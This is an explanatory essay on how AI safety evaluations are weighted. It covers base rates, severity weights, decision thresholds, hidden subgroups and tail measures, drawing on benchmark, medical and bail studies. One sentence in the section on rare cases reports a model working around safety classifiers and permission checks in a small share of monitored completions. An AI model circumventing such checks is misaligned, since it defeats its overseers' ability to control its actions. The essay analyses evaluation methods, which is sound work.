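# Weighting AI safety evaluations by the cases that decide outcomes

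## What does it mean to weight a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves when its behaviour could cause harm. Developers, governments and outside researchers all run these tests. The result is usually one figure, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refused. Weighting an evaluation means deciding how much each case counts towards that figure. Taking a plain average is also a choice of weights, because it counts a mistake that would waste a minute as much as one that would kill somebody.

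### Three forms of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. A safety benchmark might contain a thousand harmful requests and score a model by the share it refuses. Some also include harmless requests that sound alarming, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get full marks. Refusing a request that the model should answer is called over-refusal. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates.

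A monitor is a classifier or model that scores inputs, outputs or actions in live traffic for harm and can raise an alarm. Anthropic runs one on the biology questions people ask its model Claude Fable 5. When the monitor flags a question, the question goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A monitor is a safeguard, not a test, but its developers still have to evaluate it by counting how many harmful cases it catches and how many harmless ones it stops by mistake.

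In a red-team exercise, people or programs attack the system. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, calls this adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and excludes it from its guidance on ordinary evaluations. Results are usually reported as the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour.

Large developers use all three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers harmful and benign test requests, classifiers and internal monitoring, and attacks by outside red teams. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the ARIA programme of NIST, the US standards institute, adds field testing, in which people try a system in realistic settings.

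### Thresholds and errors

A monitor's score has no effect until someone sets a decision threshold, which is the score or probability at which a system or its operator switches from one action to another, such as from allowing a request to blocking it. With a threshold of 0.5, the system allows a request that scores 0.49 and blocks one that scores 0.51.

A false alarm, or false positive, stops something harmless, while a miss, or false negative, lets something harmful through. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and accepted many false alarms because it thought a miss could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it narrowed the monitor, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests.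 It rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the classifier rather than only moving the threshold, and a better classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither rate depends on how common harmful cases are, so predicting what an operator will face also requires the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

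Suppose a monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and 100 of the 10,000 requests it checks are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. If 1,000 of the requests were harmful, the same monitor would raise 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, and about 67% of its alarms would be correct.

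Test-makers often choose a base rate for convenience. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can spot errors when pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers. They wrote 1,000 readbacks and made 700 of them wrong, so that each of seven kinds of error had 100 examples. This is a sensible way to learn which errors a model overlooks, but the share of errors doesn't reflect live traffic, and they warn against using it to estimate how often pilots read instructions back incorrectly. In a red-team exercise, the base rate can be close to 100%.

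A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about a fifth of all requests that score 0.2 are harmful. Calibration on one mix of cases does not carry over to another. If a monitor is calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful. If the monitor is then used on traffic in which one request in a hundred is harmful, and nothing else changes, the odds fall by a factor of 99, to 9 to 99. The true probability is then about 8%, but the monitor still reports 90%. Yu and colleagues object for a similar reason to benchmarks that present the share of failed items as a probability of unsafe behaviour. They would rather people called it an observed frequency, since it describes only the items tested.

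### The average is already a weighting

A model that handles 990 of 1,000 test requests correctly has an accuracy of 99%. Behind that figure is a sum in which every request carries a weight of one thousandth. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put this formally. They place each of a benchmark's n items on a scale of difficulty z from 0 to 1, and write s(z) for a model's expected score at that difficulty. The benchmark score is

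S = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)]

If 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are easy, easy items get 60% of the weight, perhaps without anyone having chosen that figure. Sun and colleagues compare the benchmark's mix of difficulties with a target mix, which is the mix the evaluator cares about. Let W be the average distance items would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn the first mix into the second. Let L be the fastest rate at which one model's lead over another can change with difficulty. They prove that the lead on the benchmark differs from the lead under the target mix by at most L × W. The benchmark therefore ranks the two models correctly if the lead under the target mix is larger than L × W, but can reverse their order if it is smaller.

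They then measured 25 popular benchmarks against an even spread of difficulty, and 10 had a W of 0.10 or more. This count doesn't by itself show that any safety score is wrong, because the benchmarks mostly test ability in fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine, and an even spread is only a neutral default, but the same arithmetic applies to any average.

The proportion of harmful to harmless requests in a safety test matters in the same way. Say a cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 80% and answers 95%. If four-fifths of the test requests are harmful, the cautious model scores 92% and the permissive one 83%. If four-fifths are harmless, the scores swap. An evaluator who reports only the total has therefore chosen a base rate of harmful requests and given both kinds of error equal weight, perhaps without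 meaning to.

Weights also enter when evaluators combine whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses average scores to put many benchmarks on a common scale, notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones in effect doubles its weight. Better statistics do not correct for a benchmark whose mix of questions is unlike real use. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ clearly on the first but not the second, but neither measure corrects for an unrealistic mix.

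How far off can the mix be? Yu and colleagues took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, from a safety benchmark called AIR 2024, and combined them with estimates of how common each kind of request is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Multiplying the share of requests that the model did not refuse by their frequency gives the last column below. (For violence and sexual content the paper prints different products, which do not follow from its formula.)

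| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful requests not refused, per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 15 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 90 |

The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the expected failures differ by a factor of about 800. The model fails on about 10% of harmful requests if each category counts equally, and on about 15% if categories are weighted by frequency. Both figures assume that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, which may well be false.

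### Harm as a sum

Frequency is still only part of the story, because the table treats an unrefused request about self-harm as no worse than an unrefused request for sexual content. Severity, meaning how much harm an error causes, has to come in separately. With both in place, the expected harm from releasing a system is

harm = N × Σ (f × e × c)

Here N is the number of requests, and the sum runs over every kind of case. For each kind, f is its share of requests, e is the probability that the system gets such a request wrong, and c is the harm caused by one such error. The EU's AI Act likewise defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A plain error rate equals harm per request only when the test has the same mix of cases as real use and every error causes one unit of harm.

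Suppose two systems each handle 10,000 requests. System A makes 100 errors, all trivial. System B makes 50 trivial errors and 10 severe ones. We give each trivial error a weight of 1 and each severe error a weight of 100.

| | Trivial errors | Severe errors | Accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 100 |
| System B | 50 | 10 | 99.4% | 1,050 |

B is more accurate but does more than ten times the harm. This result depends on how harmful a severe error is. B's total harm is 50 plus ten times the harm of one severe error, so the two systems tie when a severe error is 5 times as harmful as a trivial one. Below that ratio, B is the better choice.

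Real weighting schemes use ratios above, below and exactly at that break-even ratio. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of how language models sort patients by urgency in Nigerian primary care, gives its three levels of severity the weights 1, 2 and 4. At a ratio of 4 to 1, system B would do slightly better, with 90 against A's 100. Chang and colleagues had 40 air traffic controllers rate how serious it is to miss or misread each part of an instruction. An aircraft's altitude received a weight of 1.0 and the name of the controller to contact 0.2, and at that ratio A and B tie. Nobody designed these schemes to compare A and B, but they show how much the result can depend on a ratio that most evaluators never state. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

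The number of requests a model receives can matter as much as how much harm each failure does. In one of Yu and colleagues' own tests, on scenarios about suicide attempts by American teenagers, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave an inadequate response 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that the potential harm from gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times that from claude-sonnet-5, largely because they assumed that gpt-5.6-sol had 59% of the teenage users and claude-sonnet-5 had 3%. Those shares are rough proxies, and the estimate is an illustration, not a count of people harmed.

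### Four kinds of case

People who want evaluations to concentrate on "the hard cases" may have any of four things in mind.

A borderline case is one whose estimated probability of harm is close to the decision threshold. Suppose a student asks which part of a snake's venom lowers blood pressure, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 estimates the probability of harm at 0.48. A biologist would call the question harmless, since research on it led to a common heart drug. It is still borderline for this monitor at this threshold, though retraining the monitor could move the estimate far from 0.5. Some researchers use the word differently. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), human reviewers graded responses as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. These grades describe how safe a response is and don't involve a threshold for action.

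An ambiguous case is one on which informed people disagree about the right answer. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to explain how a policy classifies a certain dangerous request. The user may want an analysis of the policy or the dangerous material itself, and two careful reviewers could mark the same reply differently. A monitor may still give the request a confident score, such as 0.03 or 0.97, but that score does not resolve the reviewers' disagreement.

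A severe case is one in which an error does great harm. For example, a controller clears an aircraft to climb to flight level 250 (about 25,000 feet), the pilot reads back 350, and the system that checks readbacks marks it correct. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident can serve as a legal standard for severity. It includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

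Severe cases are not always borderline. Suppose someone asks for instructions to make a nerve agent and says they are for an attack. The monitor scores the request at 0.99, far above any threshold an operator would choose, and no reviewer doubts the right answer. An error would have to come from something else, such as a software fault that let the request skip the monitor, and it could be disastrous.

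A rare case is one that seldom occurs in real use. A request to translate a pancake recipe into Faroese is rare, and a mistake in the translation would hurt nobody. Rare cases can also be worrying. For example, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

The four kinds overlap, but each relates to a different part of the harm sum. Rarity means a low f and severity means a high c. The two can vary independently, which is why *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has evaluators rate the likelihood and severity of harm on separate seven-point scales. Borderline cases affect e, since a small change in the score or the threshold would change what the system does. Ambiguity has to be resolved first, because errors can't be counted until people agree on the right answer. All four differ from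 decision relevance, which is how much getting a case right or wrong changes the action taken and the harm that follows.

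## What do average scores hide?

A medical diagnostic test can look better in a study than in a clinic. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, attributed this partly to the choice of patients. If a study compares people who are plainly ill with people who are plainly well, almost any test will separate them. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought better studies might have prevented the early optimism about two tests, one of which measures a protein linked to cancer, and the disappointment that followed.

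### The spectrum effect

Researchers now call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) attributes it to the fact that many illnesses come in degrees and every measurement contains some error. A small error in measuring blood sugar can misclassify a patient whose true level is near the cut-off for diabetes, but not one whose level is far above it. The test's error rates therefore depend on how many people in the study are near the cut-off.

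In a hypothetical example, a doctor reads two studies of a test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 3%. The second tested a cross-section of the general population and found rates of 72% and 8%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and a 50% chance by the second's.

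A monitor's error rates can shift in the same way, because they depend on how clear-cut the cases are. If developers test a monitor on blatant requests for weapons and ordinary homework questions, it will probably do better than it would on live traffic with more borderline cases.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the effect directly in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They took 856 blood samples from a German population study and compared several Covid antibody tests with a laboratory measure of how well each sample neutralised a stand-in for the virus. Values of 20 or more counted as positive. When they removed the 241 samples with values between 1 and 100, one commercial test's true positive rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, from 85.3%, and another's reached 100%. On the remaining, clear-cut samples, the tests did about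 as well as their manufacturers had reported. The researchers set the limits of 1 and 100 in advance and ran the comparison only once, so they weren't searching for a dramatic result.

### Hidden groups

An average score can hide how a model performs on difficult cases, even when the test set includes them, if those cases are a minority that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

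Their most worrying example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. The radiologist labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or undrained, and the team compared the AUROC for each group. AUROC is the probability that a random image of a collapsed lung scores above a random image without one. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without.

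About 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while one treated with a drain is usually benign, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model did on the patients who needed it least. The published figures can't all describe the same images, because combining the two groups in that proportion would give an overall AUROC of 0.91, not 0.87.

Another model in the same paper found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, so 6% of the fractures accounted for about a third of the misses. But a hidden gap doesn't always matter. A third model, which sorted bone and joint X-rays into normal and abnormal, had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The researchers thought the lower score was unlikely to affect patients, because the disease is rarely a significant finding and rarely causes rapid complications.

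To find groups that nobody has labelled, experts can list the ones they consider important and label them in advance, but this misses any group they don't think of. They can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, or have an algorithm sort similar cases into clusters and then compare the clusters' error rates. When Oakden-Rayner's team tried clustering on the chest X-rays, patients with drains made up 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one. On the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters didn't usefully separate the groups.

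According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard check for hidden weaknesses is still to break results down by recorded attributes, which can't reveal a weakness tied to an unrecorded one. Methods that train a model to do better on its worst-performing group have a similar limit, since *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that they typically assume the groups are known.

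A model can avoid this failure, though. In a 2021 study in *BMJ Open*, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested a more comprehensively trained model on collapsed lungs and found no subgroup in which it did meaningfully worse than overall. Its AUROC was 0.981 for simple cases and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form.

### Severity at equal accuracy

Two models that make the same number of errors can differ in how serious those errors are. Wang (2026) tried to measure this in *ERRORQUAKE* for 21 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A language model wrote the benchmark's 10,000 factual questions, which cover eight subjects and five levels of difficulty. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A correct answer scores 0, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an invented court case scores 4. The scale measures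 how badly an answer would mislead a reader, which is only a rough guide to how much harm it would do.

Wang then borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes. If N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, then

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Here a sets the overall number of errors, and the slope b sets how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. With each extra point of severity, the number of errors falls to a tenth if the slope is 1, but only to about a third if it is 0.5, so severe errors make up more of the total when the slope is lower. Wang estimates the slope from the average severity of the errors above a cut-off, which an algorithm picks separately for each model.

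The main result is that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes (their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap). This count uses what Wang calls human-consensus scoring, and it falls to 31 with the scores from the language-model judges. The lower count is better documented. Three people scored only 519 answers by hand, from 15 of the 21 models. Wang also mentions a much larger set of human-consensus scores, but the appendix cited for it reports results from the language-model judges.

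Wang's clearest example shows a problem with the slope itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B each got 58.6% of the questions wrong. DeepSeek had a slope of 0.655 and Ministral had 1.122, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors were more often severe. Wang's counts of errors per million questions don't support this:

| Severity of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
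| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

The two models tie at 3.0, and Ministral does worse at the other three levels. The slopes are misleading because they cover different parts of the scale. In Wang's full results, DeepSeek's slope covers all errors from 0.5 upwards, while Ministral's covers only errors from 2.5 upwards. When Wang fitted Ministral from 0.5 as well, its slope was 0.534, lower than DeepSeek's.

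Wang set pass marks for several checks in advance and reports four failures. Two were tests of whether slopes fitted to errors on easy questions could predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard ones. The predicted and actual counts had a rank correlation of 0.44, against a pass mark of 0.75, and only 19% of the predictions came within a factor of 1.5, against a pass mark of 65%. In the third check, Wang merged the nine levels of severity into seven and then five. The new rankings of models needed a correlation of at least 0.85 with the original ranking, but the results were 0.43 and 0.16. This is a serious weakness, because in a pilot study with a human rater, only six of the nine levels could be reliably told apart. The fourth check corrected for judges who graded errors too harshly, and its result fell 0.003 short of the same 0.85 pass mark.

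The judges' agreement was modest. Wang measures it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if judges always give the same score and close to 0 if their scores are unrelated. It was 0.374 for single scores and 0.545 for the average of two. A manual review of 340 answers scored 2.0 found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. The three human raters agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.85 for their average, and ranking the 15 models by slope using their scores gave a similar order.

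The stated numbers of questions are also inconsistent. Wang describes eight subjects with 1,250 questions each, for a total of 10,000, but also says each subject has five difficulty levels with 100 questions each, for a total of 4,000. The benchmark grew from 4,000 to 10,000 questions during the project, so the smaller figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. The check that drops one subject at a time still uses the 4,000 questions, and according to the text, the error counts in the table above do too.

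A simpler test in the same paper gives better evidence because it doesn't need a slope. Wang compared how many errors of severity 3 or more each model made, and found a statistically significant difference in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B had error rates of 60.7% and 59.2%, but Llama made three times as many severe errors. These counts still depend on the language-model judges. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges flagged every answer that a person considered this severe, but only 22% of their flags were correct.

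### Tail means and tail shapes

An evaluator can also report the tail mean, which is the average severity of the worst fraction of cases. For system B in the earlier example, which made 50 errors of severity 1 and 10 of severity 100 in 10,000 requests, the tail mean is 10.5 for the worst 1% of requests and 100 for the worst 0.1%. For system A, which made only errors of severity 1, the tail mean is 1 in both cases.

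Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the shape of the tail adds anything to the mean and the tail mean. Shape describes how quickly cases thin out beyond a high threshold, regardless of how many there are. In the standard model, the share of those cases that exceed the threshold by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ is the shape. As ξ approaches 0, the tail fades exponentially. A positive ξ means a heavier tail with more extreme cases, and a negative ξ means that severity has a maximum.

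Zhou had four open-weight models complete prompts from a standard toxicity test and scored the results with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. A pilot used 2,000 prompts and one model, with and without random noise in its input. The noise appeared to raise ξ by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, and the curves passed a test of fit. But the estimates used only the worst 5% of responses, or 100 per condition. Zhou's large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the difference, so chance could easily explain the result. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that even a basic test needs about 1,570 cases above the threshold in each condition to reliably detect a difference of 0.10.

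In the larger run, all four models' scores seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, but a score that can't exceed 1 can't have a heavy tail. Toxic responses had piled up just below the maximum, where a violent threat, a rant about football and a quoted argument all scored within 0.003 of one another. Zhou replaced each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit and spreads out scores close to 1. On the new scale, ξ was between −0.18 and 0 for the worst 1% of responses, so the tails no longer looked heavy.

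Even then, one pair of models seemed to differ in shape when Zhou used the worst 3% of responses, but not with the worst 1%, 2%, 4% or 5%. Zhou's rules require a stable estimate across nearby thresholds, so the result did not count. None of the six pairs passed every check.

Tail shape could still be useful. Only one pair was similar enough in both mean and tail mean for a fair comparison, and its difference of 0.095 fell just short of the required 0.10. Zhou's test would have detected a true difference of exactly 0.10 less than half the time. But the study gives reasons to distrust Wang's slopes, which also come from a scale with a maximum and vary with the cut-off. Zhou requires at least 500 cases above the threshold, and 16 of Wang's 21 slopes rest on fewer, although Wang's simpler formula needs less data. Equally accurate models can differ in how severe their errors are, but counts of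 severe errors and tail means are safer ways to show this than estimates of tail shape.

### Consistency

An average can also hide whether a model gets the same kind of question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

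The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. This measure is so strict that one wrong answer in 24 lowers a family's score by two-thirds. If a model gets one question right on five of six tries and never misses the other three questions, the chance that four tries drawn at random from its six at the first question are all correct is one in three.

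Random slips explain only part of the shortfall. A model that failed 3% of the time, independently on each try, would get 16 in a row right about 61% of the time, well below 86%. The real failures were more concentrated. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 97.5% when it had to answer each question correctly four times, so it kept failing roughly the same dozen questions. Those failures resemble hidden stratification more than chance. About three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading an image.

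Requiring consistency made the gaps between models look much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families, with about 4 of those points due to refusals. But only two neighbouring pairs among the 18 models swapped places in the ranking. The stricter score is more useful for deciding whether a model is reliable enough for a job than for choosing between models.

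The scores also don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong at least once. Nearly all the models they later evaluated were newer than those in the panel. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, but nobody tested them on the variants or asked them to repeat their answers.

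Repeating a whole test may not reveal this kind of inconsistency. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), total scores from different runs had a correlation of at least 0.98, but only 79% of individual results were the same in all three runs. The total stays stable because results that improve offset results that get worse. A stable total is enough for ranking models, but it gives little assurance of safety if one of the unstable results is a severe failure, or if an attacker can repeat a harmful request until the model complies.

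## Are borderline cases really the ones that decide outcomes?

If averages hide the failures that matter, one remedy is to give more weight to borderline cases, where a small change in a monitor's score can change the action. But the effect on the action is different from the effect on harm, and simple algebra can separate the two.

### The cost of a wrong choice

Suppose a monitor must either allow or block each request. A miss costs 1 − c and a false alarm costs c, the same costs that Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Allowing it then has an expected cost of (1 − c)p, and blocking it has an expected cost of c(1 − p). The difference is

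(1 − c)p − c(1 − p) = p − c

Blocking has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above c, and a higher one when p is below c, so c is the best threshold for a calibrated score. Choosing the worse action adds |p − c| to the expected loss.

At the threshold this extra loss is zero, so an operator could decide a request there by coin toss and lose nothing on average. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) makes the same point about medicine. If a population's average risk equals the threshold for treatment, treating everyone and treating no one have the same expected utility.

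### The value of the truth

If the operator could learn for certain whether a request is harmful before acting on it, the expected loss would be zero. Without that knowledge, the best the operator can do is choose the action with the smaller expected loss, which is (1 − c)p for allowing and c(1 − p) for blocking. The value of knowing is therefore the smaller of these two losses. As p rises, the loss from allowing goes up and the loss from blocking goes down, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = c.

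Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) applies it to medical risk models, although the unknown there is which model is correct, not the truth about a single patient.

The table uses c = 0.1, which makes a miss nine times as costly as a false alarm.

| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Extra cost of the worse action | Value of the truth |
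|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Knowing whether a request is harmful is ten times as valuable when the probability of harm is 0.1 as when it is 0.01. It is less valuable at 0.5 than at 0.1, even though a request at 0.5 is the hardest to classify, because false alarms do little damage here and the operator should block the request anyway.

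Because real reviewers make mistakes, the value of a review depends even more on how close the case is to the threshold. If a second check flags 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, following its advice at p = 0.1 cuts the expected loss from 0.09 to 0.018. At p = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the check has no value because neither result would justify changing the action. This is the best argument for referring borderline cases to a reviewer.

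The largest avoidable losses occur when the true probability of harm, p, is far from the monitor's threshold, c, but the monitor's score is on the wrong side of that threshold. The avoidable loss is then |p − c|. A monitor with calibrated scores never chooses the worse action, so it avoids this loss. Suppose the threshold is 0.10. If the monitor scores a request at 0.08 when 12% of such requests are harmful, it allows the request, and the avoidable loss is 0.02. If it scores a request at 0.02 when 90% of such requests are harmful, the avoidable loss is 0.80, which is 40 times as large. Reviewing only borderline scores would miss this second error, because 0.02 looks safe.

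Borderline cases can also account for little of the total harm because there are few of them. Suppose an operator allows 9,900 requests that each have a 1% chance of being harmful and 100 borderline requests that each have a 10% chance, and every harmful request does the same amount of harm. On average, 99 of the low-scoring requests and 10 of the borderline ones are harmful. A reviewer with limited time should still start with the borderline requests, since each review there prevents ten times as much harm on average. But an evaluator who tested only those requests would overlook about 90% of the harm.

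### When severity varies

So far every miss has cost the same. If a miss in a particular case costs m and a false alarm costs f, the best threshold for that case is

f / (f + m)

The worse action's extra expected loss is then (f + m) times the distance between p and this threshold, and learning the truth would reduce expected loss by the smaller of mp and f(1 − p).

Suppose a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, and a miss would be 100 times as bad as usual, so m is 90 while f is still 0.1. The best threshold falls to about 0.001, so the operator should block the request. An operator who applies the usual threshold of 0.1 will allow it, with an avoidable loss of about 0.80, the same as from allowing an ordinary request with a 90% chance of being harmful.

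The value of knowing the truth about this request rises from 0.009 to 0.099. Making a miss worse would not raise it further, because the operator can always block the request, and the loss from blocking is never more than 0.1. A more severe miss therefore moves the threshold more than it raises the value of a review. Reviews become much more valuable when both kinds of error are serious, for example when a question about a poison might come from a doctor with a dying patient. If both errors are 100 times as harmful, the threshold stays the same and a review is 100 times as valuable.

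People may also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh these outcomes differently, so two men with the same probability of cancer can belong on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Marginal and average cases

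Economists who study bail, lending and policing distinguish marginal cases from average ones. A marginal case is one that a slightly stricter or more lenient decision-maker would have decided differently.

Suppose a monitor blocks 1,000 requests, of which 600 are harmful. The operator lowers the threshold and blocks another 200, of which 10 are harmful. About 51% of all blocked requests are still harmful, but only 5% of the additional ones are. With c = 0.1, the additional blocks prevent misses worth 9 and cause false alarms worth 19, so the operator should have left the threshold alone. This is hard to see in the overall percentage because most blocked requests are far above the threshold.

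The same problem can distort comparisons between groups. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine police officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches therefore succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for black drivers. The officers apply the same threshold to everyone, but the difference in success rates makes it look as though they search black drivers on weaker evidence. Economists call this infra-marginality, because the averages depend on cases well past the margin. When Simoiu and colleagues estimated the thresholds from 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that comparing success rates could mislead in practice too.

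Looking only at marginal cases is hard because decision-makers often see outcomes for only some of their decisions. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and a judge never learns whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2017) addressed this problem by using the nearly random assignment of defendants to bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia.

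Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and police rearrest 14 of them. A lenient judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and police rearrest 19. The ten additional releases led to five additional rearrests, a marginal rearrest rate of 50%, although the judges' average rates are only 20% and 24%. With a more elaborate version of this calculation, Arnold and colleagues estimated that white defendants at the margin of release were 18 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than black defendants at the margin. This suggests that judges held black defendants to a stricter standard, although a simple comparison of averages showed no bias against them.

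Other economists have questioned whether this test is logically valid. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) reply in *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)* that the criticism rests on an incomplete definition of racial bias. The dispute is about what counts as bias and doesn't affect the difference between marginal and average rates.

There is evidence that extra input changes decisions in marginal cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that judges made 30–40% more lenient bail decisions in such cases when an algorithm recommended leniency. But people also make mistakes far from the margin. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attacks with each patient's predicted risk. They found that doctors tested some patients who were predictably low-risk and did not benefit,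 while failing to test others who needed it. Changing the threshold for testing could not fix both problems, because doctors were misjudging the risk itself, partly by giving too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

### Models that predict their own refusals

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. At most one request per model was borderline, with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil concludes that models are rarely uncertain and nearly always either comply or refuse.

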